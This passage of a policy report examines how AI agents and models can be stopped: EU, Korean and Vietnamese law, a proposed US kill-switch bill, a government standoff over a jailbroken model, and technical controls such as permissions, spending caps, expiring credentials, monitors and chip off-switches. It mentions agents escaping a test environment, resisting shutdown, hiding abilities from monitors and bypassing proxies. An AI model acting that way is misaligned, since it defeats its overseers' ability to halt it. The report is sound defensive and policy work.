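Some disruption continued after 1 July, because the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that lasting restrictions could hurt the whole American AI industry, whose valuations depend on customers around the world. That risk fell when Commerce lifted the controls, but Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

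### The European Union's division of labour

The European Union's AI Act divides the power to stop AI systems between companies and authorities. Its main provisions on stopping cover high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, and general-purpose models such as Claude. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name.

| Who acts | What the Act provides | Article |
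|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Must build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state | 14(4)(e) |
| Deployer | Must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, and must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities | 26(5) |
| National authority | Can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, within 15 working days at most | 79 |
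| European Commission | Can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | 93(1)(c) |

The Commission has been able to use its power over general-purpose models since August 2026. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

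Suppose an employer's software starts rejecting every applicant over 50. Once the duties apply, the provider must have given the employer's staff a way to halt it. The employer must also suspend the software as soon as it has reason to think there is a risk. Perez points out that no public authority may halt the software directly. Officials can require the provider to disable it, but only through a slower procedure.

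The Act largely leaves companies to judge whether a risk justifies a suspension. It specifies whom they must notify, but not the order in which to halt the parts of a system that several companies run. It also doesn't define a safe state or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Providers have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its kind.

Perez also finds that the legal duty to stop a system can shift away from the company with the technical means to do it. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it becomes the new provider, even if the original company still runs the model. The original company must cooperate, but mainly in showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. In an emergency, the company responsible for the stop might have to ask another company to carry it out.

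### Seven of forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI and found that seven contain a binding stop requirement. Only three of the seven apply to systems in operation: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

Under the Korean law, the head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the responsible minister can only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so an agency might demand a shutdown of a system that lacks one. The law also does not settle which agency should act or who should carry out the stop.

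Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension.

The other four laws stop a service or one customer's use of it. For example, Chinese regulators can make a company suspend a generative AI service if the company refuses to correct illegal content. California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke, within 96 hours, the licence of a customer who has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

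The figure of seven in forty understates how common binding stop requirements are among laws that could contain them. Thirteen of the forty instruments are state laws on companion chatbots, which deal mainly with users in distress, and twelve are international, technical and corporate documents, most of them voluntary. All seven instruments with binding stop requirements are among the other fifteen. The survey also leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, as well as the export rules used against Fable 5 and the cancellation function that the EU requires of trading firms.

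Company policies do not fill the gap. In the frameworks that Perez examined, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay developing or releasing a dangerous model in some circumstances, but none of them says when it will halt a model already running. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, adopted after the Hugging Face attack, comes closer, but it applies to individual activities that trigger an alert.

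### The AI Kill Switch Act and other American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let a public official order a stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. Lieu's draft of 13 July gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

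The Secretary must find that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something that its developer or operator had not intended, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

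The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These thresholds leave out small firms, but the Secretary can change the definitions by rule. Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to block a single account, stop the model from answering, end all access or shut the system down.

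A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The Secretary has five days to answer a request to reconsider, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime, and disobeying it carries fines of up to $20 million a day.

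*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026) says the Secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The draft bill is narrower because it requires the listed incident to have already happened. A jailbreak discovered before anyone has exploited it would not qualify, so the Secretary could not have withdrawn Fable 5 based on Amazon's report.

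The draft bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack either. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they left their test environment. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could reply that the test was no longer controlled. A clause ending the exclusion once an agent reached an outside system would remove this doubt. Most of the agents also ran on a research model that OpenAI never offered to customers, and the bill covers only companies that make the relevant technology available to others. Extending the bill to internal models would resolve this.

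California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have left the decision to shut down a model to its developer. Developers would have had to be able to halt a model's training, the model itself and every derivative they controlled, state in advance when they would do so, and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would have given no public authority power over a running system. Setting the conditions beforehand would have been useful because staff could then have compared an alert with a written rule instead of debating it during an emergency.

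A much narrower Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, would have required a companion chatbot to stop responding if a user expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours. A human moderator would then have reviewed the case. Perez found that none of these three bills had become law by 4 October 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

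### Which harms an order can reach

Even a well-drafted power depends on how fast the harm develops, who notices it and where the copies are.

| Power | Harm within minutes | Harm nobody has noticed | Open-weight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Too slow | Depends on a tip, like Amazon's | Leaves existing copies running |
| EU deployer's duty to suspend | Works if the deployer's own monitor reacts in time | Starts only when the deployer suspects a risk | Covers copies run by deployers of high-risk systems |
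| European Commission's power over models | Too slow | Depends on evidence from others | Can end official distribution; leaves private copies |
| Korean emergency shutdown | Works only if an agency sees the danger coming | No effect | Covers copies whose users an agency can identify |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Comes after the incident | Requires a report within 15 days of the company noticing | Covers companies' hosted services; leaves private copies |

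An official order is badly suited to harm that takes minutes. The faulty payment agent from the earlier example, which loses $6,000 a minute, would have lost nearly $1.7 million between the arrival of Lutnick's letter and the withdrawal of Fable 5. Its losses would take more than 11 days to reach the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. For harm this fast, the law can help mainly by requiring companies to install limits and automatic stops beforehand, as market rules already do.

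None of these powers help when harm goes unnoticed, because nobody asks for an order. The 15-day reporting limit in the AI Kill Switch Act would not help either, because it starts only when the company notices an incident. The limit might not apply to a case like the Medicare breach at all, if the agent's run counted as structured testing.

Orders work best when the danger is continuing and the model is hosted, which was the situation the government believed it faced in June. The Korean law has an advantage against open-weight copies because it lets an agency address users directly.

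### Political misuse and commercial interest

The administration that issued the June order was already in conflict with Anthropic. The company had wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using them. After the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the earlier decision to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

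Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives more reason for concern that politics influenced the order. One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if nobody could make the model jailbreak-proof, the solution might be for Anthropic to change its attitude. However, a White House official said that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. Officials also told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and at least five companies besides Amazon had contacted the administration. Politics may therefore have had little to do with the order, but outsiders could not tell because the government sent it confidentially and published no evidence for it.

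A government with this power can also influence companies without using it. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group first because the administration had asked it to. OpenAI complied under protest, according to Perez, although the request rested only on voluntary agreements. A person familiar with the Fable case told Axios that the effect was "a de-facto licensing regime".

Anthropic was not impartial about the danger either. It was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and it had just launched Fable 5 with assurances about the model's safeguards. Withdrawing the model voluntarily would have cost it money and cast doubt on those assurances. Anthropic may well have been right that the jailbreak was minor, but it would have had the same reasons to say so if the jailbreak had been serious. Companies can also misjudge a danger when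 no sales are at stake, as OpenAI did when its responders let the ExploitGym test continue.

Both sides accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model. Anthropic supports such a power if it follows a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies that there was any jailbreak, but still thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable down and that the White House needs to be able to demand it. The two sides disagree mainly about what evidence an official needs and who checks it.

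The required evidence should depend on how long the stop lasts. Suppose a stop costs $10 million a day, and a real danger would do $1 billion of harm a day if the model kept running. A stop is then worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1 per cent. A credible report might justify a 5 per cent estimate on the first day. If a week of testing lowers the chance to 0.1 per cent, each further day costs $10 million and prevents an expected $1 million of harm.

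A law could therefore let an official order a brief stop on limited evidence, but have the order expire after a few days unless an independent evaluator or a court agreed to extend it. The June order had no such check, and the Commerce Department both issued it and housed the centre that tested the safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this by requiring a report to Congress and providing access to a court. But its draft sets no time limit on an order, and the Secretary who issued the order would decide the first appeal.

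An evaluator would also need a standard for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The request to fix some code would score low on what it adds, since weaker models could do the same, but it might score high on how easily people can find it, since it took little skill to write. Officials and companies could agree on every score and still disagree about the total if they weighted the criteria differently. An independent body should set the weights, because the companies drafting the standard sell or host AI models.

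## Oversight that does not depend on someone pressing a button in time

When an official order would come too late to prevent harm, it helps more to decide beforehand what an agent may do, how long it may run and what will halt it. Popovski, of the Governance Institute of Australia, argues that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability, and that organisations should concentrate on limits that keep agents from misbehaving. Limits prevent a lot of harm, and the ones described here also make it easier to stop an agent later.

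### Limits on each action

An agent cannot misuse access it does not have. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cybersecurity agencies in five countries, advises organisations to give each agent only the permissions its task requires. In one of its scenarios, a company lets an agent that installs software updates change files almost anywhere on its computers. Someone outside the IT team asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. If the company had let the agent write only to the folders that hold programs, the deletion would have failed.

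The refusal has to come from ordinary software outside the model. A written instruction never to delete logs is weaker because the model may misread it, or lose it during a long task when the program condenses earlier text to make room. The NCSC therefore tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

Narrow permissions block an action when the agent attempts it, so they work without delay, even if nobody is watching. But someone must work out what access each task needs, and an agent will sometimes get stuck without enough, so companies are tempted to allow too much. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid these problems and never reviews it. An intruder who takes over a minor tool can then approve payments under the agent's name,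 and the logs look normal. Permissions don't stop a malicious deployer, because the deployer sets them, so the provider still needs restrictions such as verified access.

A spending limit caps how much money an agent can use in a given period, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in that period, but neither limits the total over time. If the faulty payment agent went unnoticed for 54 days, as the Medicare breach did, it would lose about $467 million at $6,000 a minute. With a cap of $3,000 an hour, it would lose $3.9 million, which could still ruin a small firm. Adding a $50,000 cap on the agent's total spending would halt it after about 17 hours, even if nobody was watching.

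These caps should apply to the account, not to each agent. Otherwise an agent that creates 100 sub-agents, each with a limit of $3,000 an hour, could spend $300,000 an hour. Caps will block some legitimate work, for example when a company pays all its suppliers at the end of the month. An employee can raise the limit for that day, but the agent should not be able to.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. In an earlier trial at Anthropic's own office, it had sold metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts when employees asked. A cap on losses works well when small losses add up, as with the discounts. Requiring a person's approval is better for preventing a single expensive mistake, such as giving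 away the PlayStation.

### Approval and waiting periods

Approval is most useful for irreversible steps, such as publishing a confidential document or deleting the only copy of a file. The program that runs the agent holds the request until a person confirms it, so this method works even when nobody is watching. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and requiring a person to also approve those with high stakes.

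Approval takes time and attention. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds. Checking every action would take almost 17 hours, but checking only the 20 irreversible ones would take ten minutes. People also become less careful when they see too many requests, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 warnings. Reid and colleagues include such overload among the failures they examine in multi-agent systems. The deployer should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge its importance.

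A waiting period takes less attention. A bank might accept the agent's payments immediately but send each one an hour later, so that the deployer can still cancel it. With a waiting period *W*, the harm becomes

*H* = *r* × max(0, *T* − *W*) + *R*

because the payments from the last *W* minutes before the stop have not gone out yet. With a 30-minute response delay and a one-hour waiting period, the first term is zero, and the deployer can cancel all 3,600 wrongful payments. It must actually do so, since halting the agent does not withdraw payments the bank has already accepted.

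However, a delayed payment still goes through if nobody objects during the wait. If the response took 54 days, a one-hour wait would stop only the last hour's payments. Waiting is also unacceptable for urgent actions, such as sending an ambulance or blocking an intruder.

### Access that runs out

Unlike most credentials, which somebody has to revoke, a credential that expires ends an agent's access unless somebody renews it. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the control that a train driver must keep holding down. According to Turner, the NCSC advises giving agents' credentials the shortest workable lifetime.

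A short lifetime achieves little if a program keeps renewing the credential automatically. A company can solve this by setting two time limits. The agent's key might last an hour and renew automatically while the agent is in the company's register, while an employee has to confirm the register entry every 30 days. Deleting the entry then cuts off the agent within an hour, and a forgotten agent loses access within 30 days. The agent from the earlier example that overpays suppliers by $20 a day would lose at most $600 after its owner left, instead of $7,300 in a year.

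The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping a register of agents and keys and denying access to any that aren't in it. Organisations should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running.

Expiry will also cut off useful agents when somebody forgets to renew their access or is on holiday. A warning a week ahead and a second person who can renew would prevent most of these interruptions. It is harder to prevent people from renewing access without checking the agent. An employee who finds an agent helpful will confirm its entry every month, even if it has a fault, so expiry is much better at ending abandoned agents than defective ones.

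A fixed lifespan ends the agent's run as well as its access. It caps *D* in the formula for runs that finish by themselves. If almost all of a deployer's jobs finish within 40 minutes, a one-hour limit will interrupt few of them. Many agents' runs happened to end on 12 July 2026, which helped slow the attack on Hugging Face.

The limit must also cover any agent that takes over the original agent's work. If a program automatically starts a new agent with the old one's notes and credentials, the work continues past the limit. Longer jobs could instead require a person to approve each extension. The Australian Government's *Decommission*, part of a technical standard for its agencies, also requires agencies to shut down individual agents securely when they retire a system.

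Neither expiry nor a lifespan is fast enough for harm that takes seconds.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

A spending cap is a simple automatic stop because software can measure spending exactly, and trading halts rely on equally clear figures. It is much harder to determine whether an agent is breaking into a system or testing it with permission, so companies use monitoring software that classifies the agent's behaviour, sometimes incorrectly.

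Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day the monitor raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1 per cent of its alarms are genuine.

More generally, if *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

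*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching 99 per cent of harmful sessions instead of 90 barely changes this figure. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent raises it to about 8 per cent. The service could also use the monitor only where harm is more likely. If simple rules picked out 10,000 risky sessions that included eight of the ten harmful ones, the same monitor would raise about seven true alarms and ten false ones, but it would not check the other two harmful sessions.

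If people spent ten minutes checking each of the original 1,009 alarms, the work would take 168 hours a day, or the full shifts of 21 people. Automated monitors also miss some misbehaviour in developers' own tests, so a system may be misbehaving even when there is no alarm.

### Slowing, pausing or terminating

Terminating every flagged session would interrupt about 1,000 honest users to stop nine harmful sessions. As with official orders, a stop is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it causes. Suppose the alarm has probability *q* of being genuine, and stopping would prevent harm *B* if it is genuine but cause harm *C* either way. Stopping is then worthwhile when *qB* > *C*. A weak alarm can therefore justify a response that causes little harm, even if it does not justify a more harmful one.

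Suppose a harmful session would do another $20,000 of damage if it continued. The table compares three responses, using invented costs for the delay and lost work.

| Response | Harm prevented in a harmful session | Cost of using it | Best when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | $10,000 | $1 | 0.01 to 0.6 per cent |
| Pause it until someone checks | $18,000 | $50 | 0.6 to 17.5 per cent |
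| Terminate it | $20,000 | $400 | Above 17.5 per cent |

The limits in the last column come from comparing each response with the next. Pausing costs $49 more than slowing and prevents $8,000 more harm, so it is better if the chance of harm is above 49/8,000, or about 0.6 per cent.

In the example, about 0.9 per cent of alarms are genuine, so the service should pause the flagged sessions. Pausing all 1,009 costs about $50,000 and prevents $162,000 of harm. Terminating them all prevents $180,000 but costs about $404,000. If a reviewer then finds evidence that raises a session's chance of harm to 50 per cent, the service should terminate it. The service should also terminate flagged sessions immediately if each harmful one could do $2 million of damage, because the threshold for termination would then fall below 0.2 per cent.

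A deployer will rarely know these figures precisely, but even rough estimates can show that a response is far too strong or too weak. The deployer can also withdraw the agent's riskiest permissions, which is a middle option between pausing it and doing nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends doing this automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

The NCSC takes a similar approach to automating cyber defence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the safest actions first. These often involve advising a person. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that researchers still need to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk.

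A pause needs a deadline, or the agent may wait indefinitely with a job half finished. The deployer should decide beforehand what happens if no reviewer responds, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule. The deployer should also expect some people to trigger the monitor to disrupt the service. Starting with the milder responses limits the damage these people can do.

### Reaching every agent

Suppose an orchestrating agent has ten sub-agents and each of those has ten more, so a stop has to reach 111 agents. If the order to stop passes down from agent to agent and each message has a 1 per cent chance of failing, about two agents on average will keep running, and they could be the ones making the payments.

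It is safer for the deployer's own software to send the order directly to every agent in the register. This also avoids relying on the orchestrating agent, which may be the faulty one. Expiring credentials can provide a backup. If each sub-agent's key lasts five minutes and renews only while the agent above it has access, the ten sub-agents directly below the orchestrating agent will lose access within five minutes of it, and the hundred below them within ten. However, a brief failure of the renewal system can halt all 111 agents.

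The Australian Signals Directorate recommends assigning coordinating, reading and acting to separate agents. A deployer that does this can halt the acting agents first, since they are the ones changing other systems.

The register is useful only if each agent has its own identity. If ten agents share one password, the deployer cannot cut off one without cutting off the others, and the logs will not show which of them caused the harm. Separate identities can also help outsiders, such as the operators of a website under attack, to contact an agent's owner. According to Turner, the NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy to trace, for example by using network addresses that lead back to the owner or by adding identifying information to messages.

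Such a label works best for an agent that is making a mistake. An attacker will remove or forge it, and it may be lost if an agent acts through another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Some honest companies may also not want competitors to know which websites their agents visit.

The earlier point about cutting off both the network and the model comes from the NCSC's interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026. One way to make this quick is to send all of an agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes on approved requests. The NCSC notes that a proxy can also add the credentials to each request, so that the agent never sees them. Closing the proxy then cuts off the agent's network access and its use of the credentials together. If the agent also reaches the model through the proxy,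 it loses the model as well.

An agent can bypass a proxy if it finds another route to the internet. The NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks. A proxy that breaks down will also halt every agent that depends on it.

### Off-switches in chips

The measures so far depend on a deployer that installs them or a provider that hosts the model. An open-weight model on private machines may have neither. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a switch inside the chips that run AI models. It is a dead man's switch because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place and has no internet connection.

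Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an operation the chip cannot work without. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser. The authoriser returns a licence, signed with a secret key and valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which shrinks with every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

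The random number prevents anyone from reusing a licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, which is far harder than defeating a single lock. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip.

This switch would be too slow for most emergencies. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate users. If a licence lasts four days and the authoriser stops renewing it at a random moment, the chip will run for another two days on average. The faulty payment agent would lose about $17 million in that time. The design better suits stolen chips, or a long campaign on machines that no provider can reach.

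Withholding a licence would also stop everything on the chip, although Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or tasks. A flaw in the blocks could disable chips that people are using legitimately. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre would need new licences after every power cut before it could resume work.

Whoever holds the signing keys could shut down a large share of the world's AI computing, so the earlier worry about political misuse applies even more strongly here. A thief could use the keys to license any chip, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring independent parties to sign together. He leaves open who those parties should be, but mentions national regulators and countries in an international agreement.

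*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that controls built into chips remain "largely theoretical", whereas cloud providers can already suspend customers' accounts or limit their access to chips.

Chip designers would have to agree to include the blocks, and new chips take years to develop and longer to replace old ones. A study that Petrie cites found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the blocks, seven eighths of the total would have them after 30 months. The remaining eighth would equal all the computing power at the start, and it could still run any model it runs now.

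Petrie earlier proposed a version that uses the security hardware already in chips. It could be ready sooner but would be easier to defeat with a physical attack. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) is about slowing chips down, a milder option than switching them off.

Operators can already disconnect the power, but doing so causes the wider disruption described earlier. To limit that disruption, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against housing AI chips alongside other important computers. Cutting power to only some machines requires someone on site who knows which ones to unplug.

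### People with authority to act

Someone still has to respond to the alarms that automatic measures cannot resolve. If the monitor needs the deployer's permission to pause an agent, asking for it adds to the delay, and the deployer may be asleep, doubtful or unwilling to lose business. A contract can instead allow the monitor to pause the agent without asking.

Deployers may reasonably fear giving an outside firm the power to halt their business. The contract could limit the monitor to a one-hour pause, after which the deployer may restart the agent if the deployer records its reasons. The contract should also protect the monitor from claims over reasonable false alarms, because a firm that must pay for each mistake will hesitate to pause the agent.

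Harshil Parikh of the security vendor Checkmarx says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". This is good advice, but his statement that Checkmarx already builds agents with the controls the NCSC describes is a vendor's claim about its own products.

The NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for an agent's activity. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, in earlier guidance, the NCSC also told organisations to decide who owns, approves, monitors and can stop an agent before they deploy it. One person is not enough to oversee an agent that runs around the clock. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even without holidays or illness.

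A small firm without a monitoring service could run its agents only when someone is at work. The NCSC suggests starting experiments in office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work. This is like a staged release, except that the firm gradually adds hours of operation instead of groups of customers. Hugging Face's experience supports the advice, because the intrusion there began on a Saturday and its monitoring system did not page anyone.

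A deployer should also have a number that reaches a person at its model provider, cloud company and bank at any hour, and should give them one of its own. Otherwise an urgent message may go to an inbox like the one OpenAI e-mailed at Services Australia, which the agency checked once a day. An impostor could use the same number to shut down a competitor, so the companies should agree in advance on how to verify a caller and what a caller can request. A bank might freeze an agent's payments for an hour after a verified call, and require written evidence for anything longer.

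### Timed drills

A timed stand-down drill shows whether agents stop and whether they stop soon enough. Homeland Security Newswire advises organisations not to give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will stop when told to.

The deployer can calculate a target from the largest loss it could bear, *L*. Rearranging the original harm formula gives

*T* ≤ (*L* − *R*) / *r*

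If the firm with the faulty payment agent can survive a loss of $60,000 and expects $10,000 of residual harm, it must stop the agent within 8 minutes and 20 seconds. If stopping the agent takes 20 minutes in a drill, the firm needs faster monitoring or a lower spending cap. A cap of $2,500 a minute would allow the full 20 minutes.

Shutdown drills should be timed from when the simulated fault begins until a separate check finds no remaining activity. Drills that start with the order to stop leave out noticing and tracing the problem, which took up most of the time in the cases described earlier. At least some drills should happen at night without warning, while the agents are busy.

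Drills interrupt useful work, and a badly planned one can cause the damage it is meant to prevent. A company can rehearse most steps on a copy of the system with simulated payments, but it should occasionally test the real credentials and telephone numbers. A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten drills in a row.

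### Manual fallbacks and restarting

People are more willing to stop a system if they can manage without it. In the rule *qB* > *C*, a fallback lowers *C*, the cost of stopping. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent may have a fault that would do $100,000 of harm. If stopping the agent would cost the hospital $10,000 in cancelled appointments, it should do so only when the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. If clerks can handle most appointments by hand, so that stopping costs only $1,000, any chance above 1 per cent is enough.

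The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. A second agent from another supplier is no help if it relies on the same failed cloud company or the same stolen credentials. Staff need recent paper or offline copies of the schedule, and enough practice to use them. Staff will be slower than the agent. If clerks can handle 200 of the usual 1,000 appointments a day, the hospital should decide beforehand which patients come first.

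Keeping these skills and records up to date costs money and partly defeats the purpose of automating the work. A company can reasonably skip a fallback for an agent that drafts advertisements. For services that people's health or safety depends on, Perez argues that the law should treat failures of such complex systems as normal and prepare for them. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends designing systems so that some functions keep working when others fail and an operator can return to an earlier version known to be safe.

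The decision to restart needs as much care as the decision to stop, as OpenAI's resumption of testing on 7 July showed. None of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may resume. Perez says these rules neglect the kind of structured reopening used for Fable 5, which returned in stages that depended on evidence about its new safeguards. A deployer could similarly require an explanation of the fault, restart the agent with fewer permissions and a lower spending cap, and restore the original permissions and cap only after a period without further alarms.
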